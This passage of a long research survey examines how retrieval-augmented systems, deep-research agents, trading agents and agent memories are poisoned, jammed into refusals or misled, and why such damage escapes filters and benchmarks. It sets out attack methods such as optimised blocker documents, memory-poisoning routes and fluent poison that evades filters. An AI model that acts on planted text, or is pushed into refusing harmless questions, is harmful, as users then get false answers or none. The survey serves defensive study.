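The last column is the product of the other two. The 38–51% range in the paper's abstract covers only the reports for which the agent had retrieved the page. Results also varied by topic. Of the planted recommendations it retrieved, STORM repeated all of those for roadside assistance and none of those for cryptocurrency.

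Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov counted the sources in commercial agents' reports and found that user-written pages made up 12.1% of citations for Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% for OpenAI's agent. They did not attack these agents, because that would have required publishing false text on the live web. After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of Reddit groups on medical supplements said people were already attempting such attacks. In a further simulation with 460 questions about supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

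The hot-dog ranking of February 2026 was a demonstration in live products, but it involved no conflict between documents because it filled a data void. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain based the ranking on an invented championship in South Dakota and published it on his personal website, which gets little traffic, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Namibian Sun's reprint of his article, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, says that the chatbots sometimes noted that the ranking might be a joke. By the time Gizmodo published *You can hack ChatGPT to become the world's best anything*, Google was answering that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT had also stopped repeating the claim.

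### Answers that change from run to run

Answers can vary because the model chooses its words partly at random and because the search returns different passages. The agents in the Cornell Tech study wrote different search queries each time, and the search engine ranked pages differently, which is partly why the altered page reached them in only 57–76% of runs. A user could see the invented restaurant in one report and not in the next. In the flood-relief example, a search that returns five passages cannot show all ten false dates, so rewording the question may bring up a different set.

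*Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the case of ten dates. In its experiments, several attackers planted documents for the same question, each supporting a different false answer. The simpler version of the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 73.8% of the time on its own but only 7.6% when it competed with other attacks. The success rate of the strongest of the seven methods fell from 87.2% to 57.7%.

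This fits the dilution argument, since competing false answers make each other less likely. But Chen and colleagues measured which attacker won, and an attacker can lose either because a rival's false answer won or because the system gave the correct one. Both outcomes are failures for a steering attack, but the first is a success for a scorched earth attack.

None of these experiments measured the entropy of repeated answers, and several suppressed variation by using a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. Zhu and colleagues set it to 0, so the model always chose the most likely word, while Zou and colleagues used 0.1 and Yigit-Sert used 0.2. Commercial chatbots usually run with more randomness, so these tests probably understate how much answers vary in practice.

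### Refusals

An attack that stops a system from answering is the closest to pure scorched earth, because the attacker has no preferred answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov call this jamming in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024). They built one "blocker" document for each question and added it to stores of 2.6 million Wikipedia texts or 8.8 million web documents. Each system passed five retrieved passages, usually four of them genuine, to one of six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The blockers stopped the systems from answering 28–73% of the questions they had previously answered. The systems typically replied that they lacked information, or that an answer might be harmful or misleading.

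A program built each blocker by changing the document piece by piece and trying each version on the system, keeping changes that moved the reply closer to a refusal. This took an average of 160 rounds with 32 new versions each, or about 5,000 trial queries per question. The finished text was mostly gibberish. GPT-4 wrote other blockers in fluent prose, suggesting that the answer was unclear or unavailable. These stopped the system from answering between 1% and 53% of questions and were less effective than the program's blockers in almost every setting.

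The attack was also narrow. Each blocker affected only its own question, and rewording the question cut the success rate to 2–16%. Blockers built for the small models prevented answers to only 0–13% of questions on larger ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers that Shafran and colleagues built directly against GPT-4o prevented an answer to one question out of ten. Giving the model more passages usually reduced jamming. Going from three passages to ten cut the rate from 72% to 26% for Vicuna 7B, but only from 60% to 51% for Llama 2 7B.

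Cautious models may be easier to jam. Shafran and colleagues compared three models' vulnerability with their scores on a general safety benchmark, and the model rated most trustworthy, Llama 2 7B, was the most vulnerable. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because a model trained to decline risky questions can be pushed into declining harmless ones.

Plain contradictions seem to cause fewer refusals than blockers do. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two equally credible tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or thing, and offered "Can't be answered" as one of the options. Eight models gave this option an average probability below 10%, and only one gave it more than 50%. Models like these would usually pick one deadline if they were shown several conflicting ones.

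*IRB* (2026) found a related problem with questions that rest on a false assumption. Models that could identify the false assumption from memory often tried to answer anyway when given retrieved text. One of the DuckDuckGo queries about Trump's death was such a question.

### How models choose between sources

The models in the study by Schuster and colleagues generally favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Repetition could reverse these preferences. When two identical tables came from the same social media user and a conflicting one came from a government agency, all 13 models favoured the repeated version. When a single table carried the names of two users, the models still favoured the government agency's table. They responded to repeated text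 rather than the number of people behind a claim, so copying a page is an easy way to outweigh a better source.

Repetition mattered much less in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, where one document had almost as much effect as five. This may be because some of the false conclusions in those tests were about methods or events that did not exist, so there may have been no true page that contradicted them outright. In the test by Schuster and colleagues, every claim conflicted directly with another.

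Presentation had a clearer effect on the deep-research agents. Documents in the style of an academic paper led to the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports, compared with 53.0% for blog posts, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Attributing a paper to a less authoritative institution lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. The drop was larger for Gemini Deep Research, from 54% to 8%, although Zhu and colleagues had to supply its documents as local files instead of letting it find them online. An attacker can easily imitate an academic paper or invent an institute. A document's rank in the search results made almost no difference once the agent had retrieved it.

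The damage also depends on the format of the data. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.1's score fell by 43 points when false facts came from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entries, and by less than half as much when the conflicting information came from text. A false database entry may therefore do more harm than a false paragraph, but it is harder for an outsider to plant.

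### Whether reasoning models do better

Evidence is mixed on whether models that reason step by step before answering notice contradictions more often. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models and found that most resisted pressure to change their answers better than ordinary models did, but misleading suggestions still worked on all of them. The pressure came from a user over several turns of conversation, not from conflicting documents. *IRB* also found reasoning models more reliable when retrieval returned unhelpful documents.

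Other studies found no advantage for reasoning models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models questions from a graduate economics exam and added a passage that looked useful but was irrelevant. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall than those that cannot, but the passage lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points whether or not a model reasoned. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) reports that in most settings reasoning models handled faulty tool results worse than other models did, because they often invented explanations that made the faults seem sensible. In *ADMIT*, the reasoning model QwQ did worse than GPT-4o on FEVER at every number of planted passages tested.

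More capable models did not reliably adopt fewer false conclusions either. Zhu and colleagues tested three models with two agent programs. The model with the highest score on a general benchmark adopted the most false conclusions with one program, and the lowest-scoring model adopted the most with the other.

These results are compatible if reasoning helps models ignore obviously useless documents but not false ones that look relevant. *IRB* found that all the models it tested reasoned less when they had documents to rely on, which suggests one reason. All these experiments predate the models released in autumn 2026, which may do better.

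### Competition from true pages

Most of these experiments gave the attacker favourable conditions. In PoisonedRAG and the jamming study, the attacker knew the exact question and could add documents directly to the store, without getting past moderators or a search engine's ranking. The standard question sets also have few documents containing the correct answer to each question. On the web, a planted page about a well-known subject may have to compete with hundreds of true ones.

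Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the effect of this competition. They took five standard collections of questions and made a medium and a large expansion of each by adding more texts that gave the correct answers. The table shows the attack success rates for two of the collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, before and after the medium expansion. CorruptRAG-AK is an example of an attack that optimises each planted text individually:

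| Attack | Natural Questions | With more true texts | HotpotQA | With more true texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, simpler version | 62% | 11% | 81% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 99% | 47% |
| Jamming with an instruction | 85% | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Jamming with AI-written text | 87% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Jamming with optimised text | 59% | 1% | 69% | 0% |

The true texts helped partly by taking places in the results that planted ones would otherwise have filled. Under the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, a score for how well the planted texts got into the results fell from 0.96 to 0.48, and the share of correct answers rose from 27% to 65%. Jamming almost stopped working, perhaps because a model is less likely to refuse when several passages agree on an answer.

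These results help explain why attacks on live products have succeeded mainly in data voids. An attacker would struggle to push a national deadline out of the first five results if the ministry and dozens of newspapers had published it, but could much more easily displace a district deadline that appears only on a council's website. Accurate pages also help only if the system can read them, and many reputable news sites block AI crawlers.

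## Contradictory reports and corrupted memory in working agents

Some AI systems act on reports as they arrive, or on notes they kept from earlier tasks, so one false item can affect many later decisions. In a simulated test of military planning, contradictory reports lowered the best model's score more than three times as much as the same proportion of missing information. Saved notes can also carry an error into later sessions. In another test, a single reading of one poisoned text changed an agent's behaviour in later sessions in 15–46% of runs, depending on the memory software.

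### Military reports in WARBENCH

Several years before ChatGPT appeared, military researchers Kott and Stump (2019) warned in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* that an enemy would feed misleading information to intelligent machines, and that information does "more harm than good" unless it is useful. Militaries are now interested in using language models for data fusion, which combines reports from many sources. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points out that these reports are often conflicting or incomplete.

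*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models handle such reports. It used 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with country and place names removed and large wars reduced to single engagements. Each model played a commander and wrote a plan. In one scenario, government troops short of ammunition have to reopen a supply road past a rebel-held building next to a crowded maternity hospital.

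The researchers simulated missing intelligence by deleting 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences in a scenario. They simulated contradictory intelligence by replacing the same percentages of its tactical details with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. Every model received the same altered scenarios.

A plan could earn up to three points for its choice of targets, three for its use of forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops. The total, divided by ten, gave a score between 0 and 1. Three language models graded each plan against a checklist, and the researchers averaged their scores.

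The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.82 with 20% of the information missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. With 40% of the details contradictory, it scored 0.48, which is lower than its score with 60% of the information missing. The score of the small model Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

The three graders were also among the nine models tested, so they could have scored their own plans too highly. Li and colleagues compared the graders with human experts, but the detailed results cover legal violations in 27 scenarios, not tactical quality. Such bias matters less when comparing missing and contradictory reports, because the same graders scored both.

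### Why contradiction can hurt more than silence

When a report is missing, the remaining reports are still true, but a false report takes the place of a true one and misdirects the plan. A commander who has no news of a bridge can include a second route. A commander who receives conflicting reports about whether the bridge is intact, and simply picks one, may send the whole column to a bridge that no longer exists.

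The models in WARBENCH usually followed one line of intelligence and ignored the contradiction, instead of weighing the sources or planning for both possibilities. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models that read about 1,000 words containing two conflicting answers also almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other.

Part of the gap arises because each false report replaced a true detail, so the models lost information as well as gaining misinformation. Losing 40% of the sentences lowered Claude's score by 0.10 points and contradiction lowered it by 0.36, so the false content may account for about 0.26 points. This estimate is rough because 40% of the sentences may not hold the same information as 40% of the tactical details.

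*SIRIS* (2026) cites two other studies that support the general pattern. In one, persistently misleading feedback left models worse off than no feedback. In the other, agents recognised a conflict but used the corrupted data anyway.

Missing information can still do harm. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), models had to ask people for the facts they needed to make a plan. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model tested, produced an unworkable first plan on 58% of tasks, mostly because it had not gathered enough information. WARBENCH deleted sentences at random and left many clues in place, but a single missing fact can ruin a plan if the whole plan depends on it.

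WARBENCH also provides little evidence about command in the field. Each model received one written briefing and gave one answer. Officers in a real headquarters can question a source again, send a patrol, wait for the next report or remember that a particular observer is often wrong. They also work under fear, fatigue and time pressure, and a capable enemy would falsify the reports that matter most, not a random 40%. The test did not compare the models with human officers, who may also do badly with contradictory reports. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found no study in the literature it reviewed that measured whether AI support leads to better decisions.

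Li and colleagues ran the test in January and February 2026, and no one appears to have published a repeat with the much stronger models released that autumn.

### Faulty detectors

Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, ran a similar test on computer security. Four detectors examined records of network traffic, and a language model used their reports to decide whether each record showed an attack, and of what kind. It could also pass the case to a human analyst, which counted as an error. Zhang then made one or more detectors report the same wrong answer. The table compares two small open models with a statistical formula that weights each detector by its past accuracy:

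| Wrong detectors, out of four | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% correct | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 64–72% | 50–54% | 98% |
| 2 | 29–34% | 16–21% | 53–55% |
| 3 | 7–8% | 0% | 7% |

When one detector was wrong, the models adopted its answer in at most 2% of cases. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from cases where they abstained, which they did more often when the faulty detector reported higher confidence. When three detectors were wrong, the models gave the false answer in 39–52% of cases.

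An attacker may not need to corrupt a detector. When uncorrupted detectors disagreed, Llama declined to decide 63% of the time, although the weighted vote was right in at least 99% of the same cases. Extra disagreement could therefore overload analysts with cases that a weighted vote would settle.

The models in WARBENCH picked a side, while the models Zhang tested mostly gave up. One likely reason is that WARBENCH required a plan, whereas Zhang's instructions let a model hand over the decision. Either result would suit a scorched earth attacker. The models Zhang tested had 14 billion weights or fewer, so stronger models may handle disagreement better.

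### False news and trading agents

Invented news can similarly disrupt trading agents. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, added short invented news items to the information that an agent used to decide whether to buy, sell or hold 15 American stocks. Over roughly 10,000 decisions, the invented news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time on average, compared with 14% for text that tried to override its instructions. The study counted any change from the agent's normal decision as a success, so it measures disruption better than most tests of steering do.

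The wording mattered more than the claim. For some items, removing a sign of credibility, such as a named source, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. The main tests used the small model GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4o accepted invented facts 93% of the time, and the reasoning model GPT-5 was no more resistant.

Errors can also build up as trading continues. In *TradeTrap* (2025), an agent fed a series of fake stories overreacted to the invented crises and breakthroughs, and its returns did not fully recover. Many agents reading the same feed can make the same mistake at once. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated a market with 400 agents, and one fake headline crashed it in every run.

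People and older trading software have the same weakness. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American stocks lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. An agent could avoid such hoaxes by ignoring all surprising news, but it would then be of little use for trading on news.

### How a false statement becomes a memory

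An agent's memory can preserve a false report long after it has disappeared from a live feed. Suppose an agent reads a page that wrongly gives 31 July as the deadline for flood relief. When the task ends, the memory software condenses the session into a few notes, one of which reads "flood relief deadline: 31 July". The note may not record where the date came from. Weeks later, the user asks for help with an application, and the software gives the model that note with the request. The model now has the date from its own records but can't judge the reliability of the page it came from.

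*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text gets into an agent's memory. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing rule to save useful information, or summarise a conversation that has grown too long. Some agents also turn a completed task into a procedure for next time. Only the first way needs a command that security software might recognise. Summaries are especially vulnerable to flooding because a model may treat repetition as a sign of importance.

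Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how often each agent stored planted material and how often a stored item then affected a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a planted text had a lasting effect:

| Planted material | OpenClaw: stored × used | Lasting effect | HERMES: stored × used | Lasting effect |
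|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false fact | 8.3% × 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of an earlier task | 31.7% × 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% × 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Message repeated across several inputs | 45.1% × 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% × 69.9% | 59.5% |

The design of the memory mattered more than the type of falsehood. HERMES saves notes freely and loads them at the start of every session, while OpenClaw saves fewer notes and reads them only if it runs a search. HERMES's approach helps it learn from experience but also makes it easier to poison.

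A memory can mislead even if every entry is true. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models and changed their later behaviour by altering which genuine experiences the memory kept or the order in which the model processed them.

### How long a false memory lasts

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed poisoned text through longer periods of work. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna carried out a series of between 3 and 35 tasks, such as handling email or making payments. It met the poisoned text once, during the first task, and the researchers then watched the remaining tasks. They repeated this with five memory systems:

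| Memory system | Stored the poison | Retrieved it in later tasks | Acted on it in later tasks | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

Storing poisoned texts did little harm by itself. Graphiti kept almost all of them, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, which often omitted the poison. Even when a system retrieved the poison, the agent acted on it less than a quarter of the time. Texts that the researchers had refined by trial and error were more effective, affecting 30–71% of runs.

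The poison also multiplied, because an agent that acted on a false note could record what it had done, creating a second note that supported the first. In 18–40% of the later tasks where a system retrieved the poison, it retrieved at least one of these added notes. Deleting the original entry might therefore not be enough to remove the poison.

The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then acted on the planted text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never did with Letta. But with Memora, 45% of runs were still affected at least once. With three of the five systems, the agent also became worse at answering questions about the harmless conversations, which is more general damage than acting on the planted text.

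False memories mostly stay inactive until a related task comes up. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false notes about users in six leading models. The whole attack, from storage to use, succeeded 41–74% of the time when a later conversation concerned the same subject, and at most 1% of the time in unrelated conversations. A user could work with a poisoned assistant for weeks without noticing, then blame the model for an error caused by its stored notes.

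False text stored in an agent's memory can also affect people who never saw it. d'Oleire Uquillas's *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit* describes Princeton research on agents that manage cryptocurrency, in which a note one user planted changed how the agent served another.

Most of these attacks used text written to make an agent store or do something, so their success rates probably overstate the effect of an ordinary false web page. Dash and colleagues' test used plain false facts, which are closer to that case. An earlier attack, MINJA, got its records stored more than 95% of the time, but researchers who studied agents for health records noted that those results came from idealised conditions, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Outside academic tests, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*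 reports that the company's own testers frequently succeeded in poisoning memory during a year of trial attacks on deployed agents.

A strong model may reject a false memory if it already knows the truth. In *CMI-Mem* (2026), a memory held the false statement that Theodor Herzl spoke French, but Qwen3.7-Max answered "German" from its own knowledge. It could not correct a false memory of a new deadline or a user's preferences this way, and those are what people most want an assistant to remember.

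### How one error spreads through a task

Small errors add up in tasks with many steps. If each of n steps is right with probability p, and every step has to be right, the chance that the whole task succeeds is

P(success) = pⁿ

If a task requires ten independent steps and each is right 98% of the time, the chance of success is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%. If an attack lowers the accuracy of each step to 90%, the chance of success falls to 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35%. A drop of eight percentage points per step thus reduces the chance of completing the task by 47 points.

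The formula assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake and that the steps fail independently, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. A false note breaks the second assumption. Suppose an agent prepares ten documents for a flood-relief application, all of which depend on the deadline in its memory. The table compares ten independent 10% risks with a single 10% risk that the shared deadline is wrong:

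| Result | Ten independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| All ten documents right | 35% | 90% |
| Some right, some wrong | 65% | 0% |
| All ten wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Each document is right 90% of the time in both cases. When the documents share a premise, the whole task succeeds more often, but when it fails, every document is wrong. The failure is also harder to notice, because documents based on the same false date agree with each other. Independent errors make the documents disagree, which gives the agent or the user a reason to check. Repeating the task may fix an independent error, but it reproduces an error that comes from memory.

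If the premise is true with probability q and each of n steps independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of success is q × pⁿ. With q at 80%, p at 98% and ten steps, that is 0.80 × 0.82, or about 65%. Making each step more reliable cannot raise the result above 80%, because the premise is still false 20% of the time.

Using several agents does not necessarily solve the problem. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), the agents in a group each held part of the evidence about a story and had to work out what had happened. A majority of the honest agents reached the truth in 72.5% of runs, but in only 14.2% when one member was deceptive. Most of the difference appeared as soon as the agents began to share what they knew.

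A single agent can also carry an early error forward. Microsoft's testers found that false material introduced early in a session was very effective at biasing later steps, even though no single step looked unusual. Whether an agent recovers probably depends on whether its later steps bring in independent evidence or only build on what it has already accepted.

Contradictory notes could make an agent's errors more independent and easier to notice than one false note would. An agent that looks up the deadline separately for each document might write 12 May in one and 3 August in the next. Asking the user which date is right would often solve the problem, but *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) reports that when stored notes conflicted, asking for clarification was what agents did worst. That study did not involve an attacker, and Yang and colleagues leave the effect of several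 poisoned texts in one series of tasks to future work.

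## When the damage is hard to detect

False data is easy to miss if it reads well, concerns a subject nobody tests, or no longer has a record of its source. Testers would need about 356,000 general questions to detect a 20-point fall in accuracy in 1% of a model's subjects, but only about 60 if they knew which subject to test. Poisoned medical models have scored about as well as clean ones on standard exams. When researchers planted harmful documents in a store that several agents shared, one diagnostic method identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases.

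### Fluent false text

Most automatic filters judge how a text is written, so a false statement in good prose gives them little to detect. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a document is, then removes the least predictable ones. For a document of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. Random characters are hard to predict, so their perplexity is high. A false date hardly changes the average. Suppose a page of 500 tokens has a perplexity of 31, and someone replaces the correct flood-relief deadline with one that the model considers 100 times less likely. The perplexity rises by a factor of exp((ln 100)/500) ≈ 1.009, to 31.3. If the model knows nothing about the deadline, both dates seem about equally likely and the perplexity stays the same.

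Fluent poison can score better than genuine text. Zhang and colleagues at CISPA found that Poison Fountain's text had a lower median perplexity (31) than web pages in FineWeb (42). A classifier that rates educational value also scored it slightly higher, at 1.21 against 1.14. One of its documents listed a feature of the Python programming language as requiring version 3.20, which does not exist. Another contained a scrambled sentence, but the filters accepted it because the rest was so fluent.

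Perplexity filters catch some poisoned text. One published attack adds rare words to film reviews as triggers, and a perplexity filter removed 3.4 percentage points more of the poisoned reviews than of the clean ones. The three public web-text pipelines that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt have no such filter, and they removed poisoned and clean reviews at the same rate.

A language model can check the content of a document as well as its form, but the six that Zhang and colleagues tested were poor substitutes for human checkers. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict as the humans on 77% of Poison Fountain documents. It flagged 64.6% of them as defective and the humans flagged 68.0%, so chance alone would have produced agreement on

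0.646 × 0.680 + 0.354 × 0.320 ≈ 0.55, or 55%

The resulting Cohen's kappa is

κ = (0.77 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.49

(The study gives 0.48, from unrounded figures.) The models came closest to matching the humans on errors that a reader can check in isolation, such as a false fact or a nonexistent function. They did worse on errors that a reader can find only by reading the whole document. The humans found misuse of a real programming function in 40.4% of documents, but no model flagged it in more than 28.6%.

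### Documents that never repeat

Duplicate filters can catch a page that an attacker posts hundreds of times, but not a campaign in which every page is newly written. Deduplication removed only 16 of the 525 pages that Common Crawl had archived from Poison Fountain and the Nepenthes tarpit.

Checking data against a list of known poison fails for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues searched 2,000 Poison Fountain documents for distinctive strings that could serve as fingerprints, such as invented function names and version numbers. Every error that the human checkers confirmed appeared exactly once. The strings that did recur, including licence texts and the names of real people and organisations, came from genuine sources, so finding them elsewhere would not be evidence of Poison Fountain. They also tried comparing the names in a program with a list of known ones, but the list was incomplete,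 and this method flagged 61.5% of genuine names as invented.

A steering campaign has to repeat its chosen claim, which gives investigators something to search for, whereas a scorched earth attack can use a different falsehood each time. But these one-off falsehoods are also less likely to replace a known fact, according to the dilution argument.

### Damage in rarely tested subjects

Developers often judge a model by its average score on a fixed set of questions, and an average can hide a large fall in a small subject. Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of questions that each version of a model must answer before testers can reliably detect a fall:

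n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the accuracy before the fall and p₂ the accuracy after it. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The formula works for any two proportions, and *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* used it to plan a survey of substandard medicines.

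If accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, each version must answer

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1056) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800 questions

Now suppose accuracy falls by 20 points, but in only 1% of the subjects that the test covers. The average falls by just 0.2 points, and because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the number of questions becomes enormous:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Questions for each version |
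|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, general decline | 90% | 88% | about 3,800 |
| All subjects, damage in 1% of them | 90% | 89.8% | about 356,000 |
| Only the damaged subject | 90% | 70% | about 60 |

A slightly different version of the formula, in *Statistical primer*, gives 62 for the last row.

MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, has 14,042 questions, about one twenty-fifth of the number in the second row. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking could have been due to chance. Those three ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, so a fall of 0.2 points would be too small to distinguish from chance. Chandrahas had only the models' average scores, and comparing the models question by question might have confirmed more of the gaps.

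Testers who do not know where the damage is can test every subject separately. With 100 subjects and 60 questions on each, they need 6,000 questions, but about five undamaged subjects would seem to have changed by chance. A stricter threshold that keeps the risk of even one false alarm near 5% requires about 140 questions per subject, or 14,000 in total, which is roughly the size of MMLU and far below 356,000. This method works only if the damaged subject is on the list. A test with a section on public administration may still contain no question about flood relief in a particular district.

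Asking both versions the same questions also reduces the noise if both tend to get the same questions wrong, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores on individual questions, testers need about half as many questions. In the ideal case, where the versions give identical answers outside the damaged subject, Miller's formula reduces the number from 356,000 to about 3,900. A team could come close to this by testing one model with and without a suspect set of documents, whereas retraining a model usually changes many unrelated answers.

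Questions about the same page or passage give less information than independent ones. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true margin of error was about three times what a simple calculation showed. Sixty questions about a single ministry notice would therefore be a weaker test than the table suggests.

### Normal exam scores from poisoned models

The New York University study of false medical articles is the best-known example of damage that standard tests missed. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the poisoned models gave more harmful answers, but their scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

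The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives the number of questions in each benchmark. The last column below applies the sample-size formula in reverse to find the smallest fall that each test would detect 80% of the time, for a model that starts at 50% accuracy:

| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, common sense | 10,042 | 2.0 points |
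| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 5,153 | 2.8 points |
| MedMCQA, medical entrance exams | 4,183 | 3.1 points |
| MedQA, medical board exams | 1,273 | 5.5 points |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts | 500 | 8.8 points |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 272 | 11.8 points |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 265 | 12.0 points |

Even if accuracy had fallen by 4.8 points, the same amount by which harmful answers rose, four of the five medical tests could easily have missed it. Comparing answers question by question would make the tests more sensitive, but the number of questions is probably not the only problem. The tests cover medicine broadly, while the false articles concerned a few chosen subjects. Picking an answer from a list is also a different task from writing a passage about a treatment. And models this small may have scored close to chance on the tests, so their accuracy would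 have had little room to fall.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, researchers later tested a much stronger model, GPT-4o. Versions fine-tuned entirely on poisoned examples scored similarly on three medical exams to versions fine-tuned on clean examples, though some differences were too large to be sampling noise. The version poisoned with vaccine misinformation scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, compared with 73.6% for its clean counterpart, a gap almost four times its standard error. One poisoned with false drug information scored 6.5 points lower than its clean counterpart on PubMedQA. In other comparisons the gap was below one point, or the poisoned version did better. A developer without a clean version for comparison would have had no reason to find 69.9% suspicious.

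The same pattern appears outside medicine. Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on false claims about climate change. The share of its answers that contradicted the correct answer rose from 6.4% to 41.6% on climate questions, but by only about 6 percentage points on unrelated facts. Llama 3 showed no such rise on unrelated facts, but it had also absorbed the false claims less thoroughly.

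### No known right answer

Testers can score answers only if they know the correct ones. Users often ask a question because they do not know the answer, and with live reports, possibly nobody does. If ten pages give ten different deadlines and the ministry's own page is unavailable, no statistical method can recover the right date from those pages alone.

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves a similar limit for software that learns to control a machine from records of its past behaviour. An attacker can alter one machine's records so that they exactly match the genuine records of a different machine. Someone who has only the records cannot determine whether an attack took place, even if they know that any attack affected only a few sensors. To be certain, they need a further assumption, such as that the attacker left a long enough stretch of the records untouched.

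In a second theoretical result, *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a detector trained only on true statements typically cannot learn to recognise false statements that a language model produces. Detection becomes possible in principle if the detector is also trained on examples that people have labelled as false. The proof does not establish how many examples a detector would need, or whether the method would still work if some labels were wrong.

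*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) shows that poisoned items cannot be statistically interchangeable with clean ones, so a developer who has some data known to be clean can use it to test new data. How much clean data this takes is an open question. The result is consistent with the impossibility proofs because the clean data provides outside information that those proofs leave out. In a data void, however, a developer may have no data known to be clean.

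### Slow decline

Comparing each version of a model only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline over many updates. Suppose accuracy falls by half a percentage point with each update, from 90% to 86% after eight. Testing the first two versions on 3,800 questions would detect the drop between them about one time in nine, and detecting it reliably would take about 58,000 questions. Reliably detecting the full drop between the first and last versions would take about 1,000. Developers therefore need to keep old versions and an unchanged set of questions, although some correct answers will change over time.

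There is little evidence that poisoned models decline slowly. In Churina and colleagues' experiments, models exposed to repeated falsehoods usually switched suddenly to the false answer. A sudden switch is easier to detect, but only for someone who tests the model on that particular fact before and after the switch.

### Errors that would have happened anyway

All models make mistakes, and large collections of text always contain errors, so finding an error does not show that anybody planted it. By some measures, Poison Fountain's code looks more reliable than ordinary code. Zhang and colleagues checked programs for references to outside components that do not exist. The failure rate was 3.0% for the poisoned code and 10.0% for code from The Stack, a public collection. Among Python programs that used the language's standard library, 3.4% of the poisoned ones referred to something nonexistent,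 compared with 3.8% of the real ones.

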